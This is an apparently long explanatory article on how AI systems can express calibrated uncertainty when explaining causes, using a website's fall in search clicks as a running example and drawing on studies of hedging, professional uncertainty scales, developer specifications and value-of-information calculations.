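GPT-4o's values reflect how its use of each phrase related to its success. Duan and colleagues describe the difference between humans and models as one of interpretation, but they did not ask GPT-4o what "very likely" meant. A model could interpret the phrase just as people do and still use it for answers that are often wrong.

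The 0.000 for "likely" is also hard to take literally, since it would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word. All eleven published values are multiples of 1/31, to three decimal places. That would happen if the researchers had ranked 32 phrases and spread the ranks evenly from 0 to 1, in which case 0.000 would mean only that "likely" came last. It is therefore safer to read the values as a ranking than as accuracy rates. People rank "very likely" well above "I think", but for GPT-4o on these questions, "I think" was the better sign of a right answer.

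How probable a phrase sounds also differs from how willing people are to act on it. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with each of a range of phrases. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the figure was 52%, for "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and for "I am certain it's" 96%. For "I'm not sure, maybe it's", it was only 4%. Yet in the table by Duan and colleagues, the similar phrase "I'm not sure, but it may be" has an average of 0.53. People may think such an answer has an even chance of being right and still not want to rely on it. (All of the reliance figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small gaps mean little.)

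### Numbers, labels and words

Giving confidence as a percentage avoids doubt about what number a phrase stands for. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared percentages with words in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or medicine doses. Some saw a percentage below the answer, either 85% or 30%. Others saw a label reading high or low confidence, or an answer with source icons and wording such as "Plant experts agree".

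High confidence raised an answer's perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between confidence expressed as percentages, as labels and through wording. People also rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

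Wording had a much clearer effect in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. One reason may be that their participants rated 40 answers and saw all three levels of certainty, so they could compare "not sure" with "sure". Warren and colleagues showed each person a single answer, which they suggest may have weakened the effects. An owner who asks one question about a fall in traffic is in a similar position to those participants, while a regular user might learn to notice when an assistant sounds less sure than usual.

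A percentage can still mislead because people may interpret it differently. The same researchers interviewed eight people, aged 16 to 29, about what an AI's stated confidence meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If an assistant told the website's owner it was 67% confident that lower demand caused the fall in clicks, the owner might conclude that demand accounted for 67% of the fall.

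None of these experiments showed people a phrase and a number together. Writing "likely (about 67%)" should narrow the range of numbers that readers attach to "likely", but the writer would still have to state what the 67% is a probability of.

### Do people prefer confident advisers?

Developers might object that if people like confident advisers, they may ignore an assistant that admits doubt, or switch to one that doesn't. This objection combines claims about what people like, how they react to mistakes and how well they make decisions, and the evidence for each is different.

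There is some evidence that hedging makes people less willing to use an AI system. In the study by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91, and one participant called the system "very non-committal". But impersonal hedges did not reduce it (3.36), and neither kind significantly changed how trustworthy people said the system was. Half of the answers were hedged whether or not they were right, so people may also have disliked hedging that seemed arbitrary.

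People say they want to know when an AI is uncertain. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 72% said so for financial planning. However, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment participants initially trusted percentages less than labels. People's stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to which answers they favor, which matters if developers train models on people's choices between answers.

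Warren and colleagues later told each participant whether the chatbot had been right. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when it had been wrong and rose by 0.45 when it had been right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. They see the larger fall after high confidence as a reason for cautious confidence indicators. But high confidence had also made people's first impressions more favourable, so the larger fall doesn't prove that they ended up trusting the chatbot less. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference once people knew whether the chatbot had been right.

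*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper that reviews earlier research, describes a similar result by Rechkemmer and Yin. An AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was correct, but the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted its advice.

These results are less reassuring for causal advice, because the website's owner may never find out what caused the fall in clicks. If the assistant blames the rewrite, and clicks recover for some other reason after the owner restores the old guides, the wrong diagnosis will look correct. A confident adviser can therefore keep the benefit of sounding sure even when it is wrong.

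People pay some attention to hedges, but doubting an answer only helps if they have a way to resolve the doubt. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also chose their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped people tell which answers were doubtful, but they still did not choose better answers because they knew too little about the subjects.

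*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports the same obstacle in earlier work on confidence scores. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. The participants in the study by Kim and colleagues could look things up, which may be why hedging improved decisions there. Those in the first-person group reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The website's owner is in a position closer to theirs and can check search positions, page-by-page clicks and Google Trends.

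Showing uncertainty in more detail won't necessarily encourage such checks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared different places to mark uncertainty in an AI's answer. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marking the relations stated in the answer led them to click fewer links, search the web less, and report relying more on the AI, including on its uncertainty markings. Marking the answer as a whole lowered their confidence in their own final answers. An owner who sees the uncertainty already marked might feel that the checking has been done.

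### A list of causes instead of one hedge

Steyvers, Kim, Warren and their colleagues all studied uncertainty expressed about a single answer, so none of them measured how people react to a list of competing causes. They also used questions with known answers and did not ask people to explain why a particular event had happened.

If the assistant lists a ranking update and lower demand as possible causes alongside the rewrite, the owner learns what else could be true and what to look up, which "I'm not sure" doesn't tell them. Such a list could help people who, like the exam-takers, recognise a doubtful answer but can't think of a better one. But it also makes the answer longer, and longer explanations raised trust even when they were no more informative.

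People may also have trouble combining the hedges in a list. Suppose an assistant says that lower demand is likely, and that the rewrite, a ranking update and a measurement error are each possible. With the average human readings, these come to

$$0.655 + 3 \times 0.464 \approx 2.05$$

If exactly one of the four possible causes is responsible, their probabilities should add up to 1. The reader has to lower the probabilities that the words usually convey, but the sentence doesn't explain how. A reader who instead gives each cause an equal probability would put demand at 25%, while the Bayesian calculation put it at 67%.

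Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not change how sure people feel. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively, and the differences were not significant. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, whichever explanation they saw.

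An experiment could give people the records of a website whose clicks fell for a known reason. Each person would also get an AI's unhedged answer, hedged answer or list of possible causes, all of the same length. The researchers could then record which explanation people believed, what they checked and whether they chose a step that would have brought the clicks back. Confidence ratings alone would not show whether the list helped, since a website owner might feel just as sure after reading it but check the site's search positions before restoring 40 guides.

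## What should an answer say when several causes remain possible?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their models should express uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, released in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even if official bodies disagree, and should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

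An unqualified statement may match the model's own confidence and still go beyond the evidence.

Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. "Your clicks fell right after you rewrote the guides" may be true, but as an answer to "Why did my clicks fall?" it implies that the rewrite caused the drop without giving a reason to think so. Vague answers can break the honesty rules too. Anthropic calls it epistemic cowardice to give a deliberately noncommittal answer to avoid controversy or placate someone.

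Claude may answer within a framework if the context makes clear what the answer takes for granted, but this exception could cause trouble with causal questions. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the person asking can tell that the answer assumes it does. An assistant might treat "Why did the rewrite hurt us?" the same way, but the website's owner may take the answer as confirmation that the rewrite did harm.

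OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) included "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours in the first draft of its Model Spec. One example in the draft is a causal question, although OpenAI used it to illustrate a rule about medical advice. Someone gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. OpenAI marked "You have orthostatic hypotension" as the worse answer. The better answer began by noting that dizziness can have many causes. It then gave the same condition, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing, as the typical explanation, listed common triggers such as dehydration and some medicines, and explained when to see a doctor.

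OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The change about premises is relevant when an owner asks why the rewrite hurt the site.

Published rules describe what a developer wants its models to do, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. It lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among several behaviours that often need different training techniques. OpenAI also expects communicating uncertainty well to depend on broader skills that written rules can't fully capture.

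*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations to test 225 specific points in it. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

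These overall rates combine how well the models express uncertainty with instruction following, safety, style and much else, and the test has fewer than three conversations per point. A model could therefore score 89% and still name a single cause whenever someone asks why traffic fell. Guo and Wolfe themselves advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each situation is or how often it comes up.

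Microsoft advises designers of AI products to use words such as "will" and "is" to communicate high performance, and "may", "might" or "probably" to communicate that a system can make mistakes. This advice works better if designers apply it to each claim. Wording based on an assistant's overall performance would make all its answers sound equally confident, even if that level of confidence suited the average answer.

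### How other professions separate kinds of uncertainty

Experts who advise governments have also been slow to say how confident they are. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent complained that his colleagues were reluctant to do so explicitly, and the problem largely persists. Climate scientists have been similarly resistant, although readers had inferred more confidence from some of their imprecise forecasts than the scientists intended.

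Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors now have formal systems for this. Each separates two judgments that a single "probably" would blur.

| System | One judgment | The other judgment |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 (US intelligence) | Likelihood: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%), almost certain (95–99%) | Confidence in the basis for the judgment, which analysts usually give as low, moderate or high |
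| IPCC guidance (climate science) | Likelihood: exceptionally unlikely (0–1%), very unlikely (0–10%), unlikely (0–33%), about as likely as not (33–66%), likely (66–100%), very likely (90–100%), virtually certain (99–100%) | Confidence, based on evidence and agreement: very low, low, medium, high, very high |
| GRADE (medicine) | Certainty of the evidence: very low, low, moderate, high | Strength of the recommendation: weak (also called conditional) or strong |

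Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for analysis in US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to report how likely something is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They must not put the two in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

In August 2021, US intelligence agencies summarised their assessment of how the COVID-19 pandemic began. This is a good example because it concerns the cause of a single past event. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an infected animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Readers could see which explanation each favoured and that most of them thought their evidence was thin.

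The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) bases confidence on the quality, amount and consistency of the evidence and on the degree of agreement. In 2013, the panel concluded that human influence was "extremely likely" (at least 95%) to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. In 2021, it said it was "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The 2021 statement makes a different causal claim, and it takes less evidence to establish that something contributed to an outcome than that it was the main cause. IPCC guidance also lets scientists state a finding as fact if the evidence for it is overwhelming.

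GRADE, which many groups use to write medical guidelines, rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. If a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin starts bleeding inside the skull, doctors can strongly recommend reversing the drug's effect even when the evidence for doing so is of low certainty, because waiting could be fatal. An assistant that used a single "maybe" for both the cause and its advice could not show that it was unsure of the cause but strongly recommended the action.

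Using these scales in a chat would cause problems, though. On the timing alone, the rewrite was the most probable cause, at 43%. ICD 203 labels that probability "unlikely", while the IPCC scale labels it "about as likely as not". An owner who read that the rewrite was an unlikely cause might not realize that it was also the most probable one.

An assistant can say in ordinary words which cause is most likely and, separately, how much evidence it has, as in "Lower demand is the most likely cause, but I only have two weekly totals a month apart."

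### Rules for naming a cause

None of these systems deals specifically with an assistant that has to explain why something happened. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints a set of rules that comes closer. Its benchmark gives AI agents 31 planning problems from paid consulting projects, such as where to move shared bicycles between stations. The agents can question a simulated client, a language model that answers from a list of approved facts. The client's instructions include rules for explaining anomalies.

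The client must distinguish confirmed facts, conclusions that follow directly from known rules, and hypotheses that still need checking. It may say that a condition would have a certain effect, but this doesn't confirm that the condition caused the anomaly. If nothing supports an explanation, the client must not present it as a cause, even with "possibly" added.

To call something the main or most likely cause, the client needs evidence that it is more important or more likely than the others. Showing that it would push the result in the right direction or that it fits one example isn't enough. A harmful rewrite, a ranking update and a drop in demand would all reduce the website's clicks, so the fall in clicks doesn't show which matters most. The steady search positions and the drop in searches do help rank these causes.

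If a question depends on a premise that the client can't confirm, the rules also require the client to say so first, rather than begin with broad agreement and leave the crucial doubt until the end. If a user asks why the rewrite hurt the site, an assistant following this rule would start by saying that the rewrite may not have been the main problem.

Human experts checked how well the simulated client kept to its evidence. With the best of three methods for selecting facts, the evidence supported 98.7% of the client's factual claims on standard questions and 96.6% on questions meant to cause errors. Wang and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without the causal rules, so these figures don't show how much the rules helped.

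Some of the rules would make an ordinary assistant worse. The client may not use background knowledge or industry experience to fill gaps in the facts, and it may not add advice or a list of things to check. Like the bounded prompt in the study by Zhu and colleagues, these limits would stop an assistant from suggesting a ranking update that the owner hadn't mentioned. It would be better to let the assistant suggest causes from general knowledge, as long as it says that the owner's data doesn't yet support them.

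### The parts of an answer

Put together, these rules suggest what a causal answer should contain.

The answer should begin with what someone observed, and state it plainly if the measurement is sound. The reader can then see which parts were observed and which are interpretation. ICD 203 requires the same distinction between the underlying information and the analyst's assumptions and judgments.

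The answer should next give the leading explanation and the evidence that favors it over the others. Without that evidence, the owner can't judge whether the explanation leads because of the data or was only the first to come to mind. The answer should also specify how much of the loss the cause is supposed to explain. "The rewrite reduced your traffic" could mean that the rewrite accounts for 50 of the lost clicks or all 2,000.

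The answer should name the other causes that fit the evidence reasonably well. Settling on a diagnosis without considering the alternatives, which doctors call premature closure, is a common source of misdiagnosis. The answer should also give the evidence for or against each alternative, so that the owner has a reason to check one before another.

The assistant should also disclose relevant things it hasn't checked. "I found no sign of a technical fault" could mean that it examined the crawling reports and found nothing, or that it never saw them. Only the first is evidence against a fault.

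Finally, the answer should identify a finding that would change the conclusion, so the owner has something specific to look for. This also tests the answer, because an explanation that no finding could change isn't based on the evidence. Under ICD 203, analysts should similarly identify, where appropriate, signs that would change how uncertain a judgment is.

These parts don't need headings or a fixed order, and one sentence can often do the work of two.

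### Three replies to the website's owner

Suppose the owner has sent the assistant more data than the original two totals. Weekly clicks fell from 6,000 to 4,500 on the 40 rewritten guides and from 4,000 to 3,500 on the untouched pages. The guides kept their positions in the search results, while Google Trends showed fewer searches for their topics. The assistant has no figures for earlier months.

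A uniformly confident reply might read:

> The rewrite cut your clicks by 2,000 a week. The new guides don't answer searchers' questions as well as the old ones did, and that has hurt the rest of the site too. Your traffic will recover if you restore the old text.

A uniformly hedged reply to the same evidence might read:

> Your clicks appear to have fallen by around 2,000 a week. The rewrite may have contributed, but the drop could also reflect lower demand, a ranking update, a technical fault or a reporting error. You might consider restoring the old text.

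And a reply that grades each claim might read:

> Your search clicks fell by 2,000 a week, but the rewrite probably accounts for less than half of that. The pages you didn't touch lost 12.5%, so something else was reducing your traffic too. Falling demand is the most likely reason, because your guides kept their search positions while fewer people searched for their topics. The guides lost 25%, which is about 750 clicks a week more than they would have lost at the other pages' rate. The rewrite may have caused that extra loss, but demand for the guides' topics may also have fallen faster than demand for the rest. I haven't seen figures for earlier months. If the guides' clicks were already falling faster than those of your other pages, the rewrite probably caused fewer than 750 of the lost weekly clicks, and possibly none.

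| Part of the answer | Confident reply | Hedged reply | Graded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Clicks "fell" | Clicks "appear to have fallen" | Clicks "fell" |
| Leading explanation | The rewrite, for the whole loss | None | Falling demand for most of the loss, and perhaps the rewrite for about 750 clicks |
| Support for it | None | None | Losses on untouched pages, steady positions, fewer searches |
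| Serious rivals | None | Four other causes, with nothing to tell them apart | A steeper fall in demand for the guides' topics |
| What the assistant hasn't checked | Nothing mentioned | "Many factors" | Earlier months |
| What would change the conclusion | Nothing | Nothing | Signs that the guides were already losing ground |

The hedged reply is the worst of the three on the size of the fall. The owner counted the clicks, and nothing suggests a miscount, so "appear to have" adds doubt where there is almost none. It also makes the later hedges harder to interpret, because the reply hedges a measured total as much as a guess about technical faults.

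The losses on the untouched pages are evidence that something other than the new text was at work, but the confident reply presents them as further harm from the rewrite. The new guides could have caused those losses by lowering Google's assessment of the whole site, but then the guides' own search positions would probably have slipped, and they held steady. The reply also gives a reason for the harm, that the new guides answer questions less well, but none of the figures measure this.

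All five explanations in the hedged reply are possible, but the assistant ignored the evidence the owner sent, which makes some of them more likely than others. It could have written the same paragraph about any site whose traffic had fallen, without seeing any figures.

The wording of the graded reply changes with the evidence, from "fell" for the count to "probably" for the rewrite's share and "may have" for the cause of the extra loss. Even a reader who interprets those words loosely can see the reasons behind them. A later test could also show that the graded reply was wrong, whereas the hedged reply is consistent with any result. For example, if the test showed that the rewrite had reduced the site's clicks by 1,800 a week, the graded reply's claim that the rewrite accounted for less than half of the loss would be false.

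Both other replies propose restoring the old text. The graded reply makes no recommendation because it addresses only the cause.

### When the evidence is strong

A graded answer doesn't always sound cautious. Suppose the owner had run the randomised page test, rewriting 40 of 80 guides. Over the following weeks, the rewritten guides get 4,500 clicks a week and the others 5,250, a difference of about 14%. Analysis of the test gives a range of 9% to 19%. The assistant could now write:

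> The rewrite reduced clicks to your guides by about 14%, with a plausible range of 9% to 19%. You chose which guides to rewrite at random, so lower demand or a ranking update would have affected both groups alike.

The main claim has no "may" or "probably" because the remaining uncertainty is about the size of the effect, which the range expresses more precisely than a hedge would. If the assistant wrote that the rewrite "may have contributed to" the lower clicks, the owner could not distinguish this result from the weak evidence of the earlier comparison and might not think it worth acting on. Anthropic's rule on calibration also applies here, because it covers conveying too little confidence as well as too much.

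The assistant can say plainly that the rewrite reduced clicks to the guides over those weeks, but the test doesn't show which change to the text was responsible. To blame the new titles, the assistant would need a hedge or a further test that changed only the titles. If several guides cover the same topic, it should also mention that competition between them could exaggerate the difference.

### Does grading make answers long and evasive?

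The graded reply to the owner has about 130 words, almost three times as many as the confident one. The extra length is a drawback. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can earn more trust without being more informative, and a person who wants a quick answer may stop reading before the qualification that matters.

However, most of the extra words give reasons, and the conclusion fits in one sentence: "The rewrite probably explains less than half of the 2,000 lost clicks, and falling demand most of the rest." That sentence is shorter than the confident reply and still separates the two causes. An assistant could give it first, then add the reasons for anyone who wants them. The reply after the randomised test is also shorter than the confident one, because strong evidence leaves fewer other possible causes to discuss.

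One sentence is enough if the evidence identifies the cause. If a page has disappeared from Google and its code contains a tag telling search engines to exclude it, the assistant can just name the tag as the cause. One sentence can also be enough when the evidence reveals little about the cause. With only the two weekly totals, the assistant could write, "These totals can't show why clicks fell, but comparing the rewritten guides with the pages you didn't touch would narrow it down." If clicks had fallen by an amount that is normal for the site from one week to the next, the assistant could say so without looking for a cause.

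Wang and colleagues' instructions for their simulated client set useful limits on length. A reply should normally have two to four sentences, start with the answer, mention each unknown once and end without a summary. But the client may not drop a condition that affects the conclusion to save space. In the owner's case, the reply must keep "less than half" but can omit the exact percentages.

The graded reply answers the owner's question about why clicks fell, even though it doesn't give a single cause, because the evidence points to more than one and the reply says how much each probably explains. The hedged reply is evasive because it lists five causes without favouring any, although the owner supplied enough evidence to favour one. This is close to what Anthropic calls epistemic cowardice, except that an assistant could do it out of habit, without any wish to avoid controversy.

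### Which rivals to leave out

An answer that mentioned every conceivable cause would make the serious ones hard to find. The Bayesian calculation for the website, which assumed a single cause, gave probabilities of 67% for lower demand, 16% for the rewrite, 10% for a ranking update and 7% for a measurement problem. The graded reply discusses only the first two, which is reasonable here. Even if the owner learned that an update had reduced traffic across the site, the main message would still be that most of the loss probably didn't come from the new text.

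An answer shouldn't leave out a cause just because it's unlikely, though. A hacked site may be a much less likely explanation than a ranking update, but it's worth mentioning briefly if the owner hasn't checked for it, because it could harm visitors and the owner can check by opening the Security Issues report. Similarly, the better answer in OpenAI's dizziness example describes the problem as common and usually manageable, but adds that sudden, frequent or severe dizziness is a reason to see a doctor.

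Causes that are too unlikely to mention individually can still matter when taken together. In the calculation, the ranking update and the measurement problem have a combined probability of 17%, slightly more than the rewrite. An answer that leaves them out should therefore not imply that demand and the rewrite are the only possibilities. It could say "falling demand is the most likely reason", but not "it was either demand or the rewrite".

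A rival explanation can also be worth mentioning because the owner suspects it. If the owner believes a competitor's redesign took the clicks, the assistant should say what the evidence shows about that idea, even if it is improbable. Otherwise, the owner may assume the assistant overlooked it.

### Why a blanket disclaimer carries no information

A developer could attach the same warning to every answer instead of grading each claim. In 2024, OpenAI noted that ChatGPT had a general disclaimer, independent of the model's replies, that users should check important facts.

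A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't show which answers are doubtful. Suppose an assistant gives 100 causal explanations, 60 of them right, and attaches the disclaimer to all 100. Of the answers with the disclaimer, 60% are right, which is what the reader would have expected without it. By Bayes' theorem, the disclaimer leaves the probability that an answer is right unchanged, because it is equally likely to appear whether the answer is right or wrong.

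Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and hedges 12 of the right ones and 28 of the wrong ones. Of the 40 hedged answers, 12 are right, or 30%. Of the 60 answers without a hedge, 48 are right, or 80%. This gives the reader a reason to check the hedged answers first. The hedges are informative because the assistant leaves them out of most right answers.

If the assistant writes "may" in every sentence of an answer, the owner can't tell that the total of 8,000 is reliable but the explanation for it isn't. A closing sentence such as "I could be wrong about any of this" causes the same problem.

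A general warning can still make people more careful, as the randomly placed hedges did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A disclaimer might similarly help people who greatly overestimate an assistant. But it would encourage the same caution towards good answers, and people may stop noticing a warning that never changes.

Developers therefore have reason to remove caveats that tell the reader nothing useful. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing, in response to user feedback. The hedged reply could drop "search traffic depends on many factors" without depriving the owner of useful information. If the graded reply dropped "I haven't seen figures for earlier months", it would read more smoothly, but the owner would lose the best reason to doubt that the rewrite caused the loss of 750 clicks a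 week.

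## What should a system recommend when the cause is uncertain?

The website's owner still has to decide whether to restore the old guides. As with GRADE's medical recommendations, the advice can be firm even if the cause is uncertain, because costs, benefits and reversibility also count. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two opposite examples. Doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

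### Undoing a rewrite that may not be to blame

Suppose the owner has only the timing to go on, which gave a 43% chance that the rewrite caused the fall. If the rewrite was to blame, undoing it gains $10,000 in recovered business. If it wasn't, undoing it throws away $3,000 of benefit, perhaps because the new guides sell more. The work costs $4,000 either way. Doing nothing counts as zero, and undoing the whole rewrite is worth on average

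$$0.43 \times 10{,}000 - 0.57 \times 3{,}000 - 4{,}000 = -1{,}410$$

The owner should therefore leave the guides alone for now, although the rewrite is the most probable single cause.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give a formula for the probability at which a treatment becomes worthwhile. If treating an ill patient brings a net benefit b and treating a healthy one brings a loss l, doctors should treat when the probability of illness is at least

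$$\frac{l}{l+b}$$

For the rewrite, b is $6,000 (the $10,000 gain minus the work) and l is $7,000 (the lost benefit plus the work), so the threshold is about 54%, and 43% is too low to justify acting. If undoing the rewrite instead cost $100 and lost nothing, the threshold would fall to 1%. The same 43% would then be far more than enough, and undoing the rewrite at once would be worth $4,200.

### What a test is worth

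The owner could also spend $1,000 to test the rewrite's effect by restoring a random sample of guides and comparing them with the rest. Suppose for now that the test always shows whether the rewrite was the cause, and that the owner undoes the rest of the rewrite only if it was.

| Choice, if undoing costs $4,000 | Rewrite to blame (43%) | Something else to blame (57%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
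| Undo everything | +$6,000 | −$7,000 | −$1,410 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first | +$5,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,580 |

The value of information is how much better the owner can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Without the test, the best choice is to do nothing, which is worth zero. Knowing the cause would be worth 0.43 × $6,000, or $2,580. That is the most the owner should pay for a decisive test, so at $1,000 the test leaves an expected gain of $1,580.

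If undoing the rewrite costs only $100 and loses nothing, testing first is worth $3,257, which is less than the $4,200 from undoing it immediately. Knowing the cause would be worth $57, because it would save the owner the $100 job only in the 57% of cases where the rewrite was not the cause. The owner is as unsure of the cause as before, but undoing the rewrite by mistake now costs only $100.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies the same idea to conversation. A rational speaker should ask a clarifying question when the best available action risks a large loss compared with acting on full information, so uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

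Real tests make mistakes, which lowers their value. With Böttcher and Felder's formula, if the owner would otherwise do nothing, a test is worth

$$p \times \text{sensitivity} \times b - (1-p)(1-\text{specificity}) \times l - \text{cost of the test}$$

Here p is the probability that the rewrite was to blame. Sensitivity is the chance of a positive test result if the rewrite was to blame, and specificity is the chance of a negative result if it wasn't. The table assumes the two are equal.

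| Sensitivity and specificity | Value of the information | Value after paying $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,580 | $1,580 |
| 90% | $1,923 | $923 |
| 80% | $1,266 | $266 |
| 70% | $609 | −$391 |
| 60% | 0 | −$1,000 |

In the last row, a positive result would raise the probability from 43% to only 53%, which is still below the 54% threshold, so the owner would leave the guides alone whatever the test found. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* makes the point that a medical test is worth its cost only if the result could change the decision. Even a much more accurate test may not change it. If undoing costs $100, a negative result from a 90% accurate test would leave a 7.7% chance that the rewrite was to blame, and the owner should still undo it.

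A test of 20 restored guides could easily fall short of 90%, because two or three popular guides can account for most of the result. The $1,000 also has to cover any business the owner loses while waiting.

### Free checks and questions come first

The owner can check Google Trends and the guides' search positions for free. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, steady positions and fewer searches lowered the probability that the rewrite was the cause from 43% to 16%. At 16%, even a decisive test is worth only $960, slightly less than it costs, so the owner should do the free check before paying for the test. Böttcher and Felder reach a similar conclusion about pairs of medical tests. If the doctor follows a fixed rule for combining the results, the order of the tests doesn't change the information, but starting with a cheap test that often makes the other unnecessary lowers the expected cost.

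An assistant also needs to know what undoing the rewrite would cost, and only the owner can tell it. Suppose it considers costs of $4,000 and $100 equally likely. If it can't ask, its best advice is to test first, which is worth $2,418.50 on average. If it can ask, it can recommend testing when the cost is $4,000 and acting immediately when it is $100, which is worth $2,890 on average. Asking is therefore worth about $470, even though the answer doesn't help explain why clicks fell.

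In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that has an AI agent ask a question when the expected gain exceeds the burden on the user. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the largest advantage (up to 1.36 points on their utility scale) in a setting where questions placed a high burden on the user.

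### Acting before anyone knows the cause

When a server fails, waiting for a diagnosis can be the most harmful choice. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as possible before looking for the root cause, for example by diverting traffic from a broken cluster of servers to working ones.

This is good advice for an assistant too, especially when the step is reversible. An owner who keeps a copy of the new guides can put them back if restoring the old ones doesn't help. Moving the guides back to their old addresses is harder to reverse, because rankings could fluctuate for weeks after each move. An assistant can recommend a reversible step on weak evidence, but it shouldn't imply that it has found the cause.

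### Whether models can weigh costs against confidence

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can choose a box straight away, or check one first and accept a smaller reward. For example, if each check leaves 60% of the reward, the model should stop checking once it is more than 60% sure that a particular box holds the prize.

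The model followed the best policy in 23% of 100 puzzles when it wasn't given the probabilities and in 94% when it was. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because nobody can work out the best policy without the probabilities. But the second figure shows that a small model can do this reasoning. When the model had the probabilities but its step-by-step thinking was turned off, it followed the best policy only 20% of the time.

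The gain was much smaller on a more realistic task, in which the model could answer a question from memory or take a penalty to look up the answer. Giving the model a corrected estimate of its own accuracy raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

Other evidence on whether models act on their stated confidence is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models accept or decline contracts and found their choices roughly rational, given the chances of success they reported. The standard was lenient because it allowed for any attitude to risk. But the models Ghosh and colleagues tested often skipped questions where they had claimed at least 90% confidence.

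A wrong probability also leads to bad advice, even when the arithmetic is correct. An overconfident assistant that was 90% sure the rewrite was to blame would recommend the expensive step of undoing everything, valuing it at $4,700 when it is really worth −$1,410. It would also reject the $1,000 test that could have exposed the mistake, because at 90% even a decisive test would be worth only $700.

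### Repairing a system without explaining it

An assistant may also find a fix that works but misunderstand why it works. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scores the fix and the explanation separately. In the repair part of the benchmark, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and an AI agent can run 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix.

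A hidden causal model determines the result of every possible experiment, so the researchers can calculate what any fix would achieve. The agent sees only a description of the system, with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. In each experiment, it can record 400 units as they currently run or change any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also analyse the data with code.

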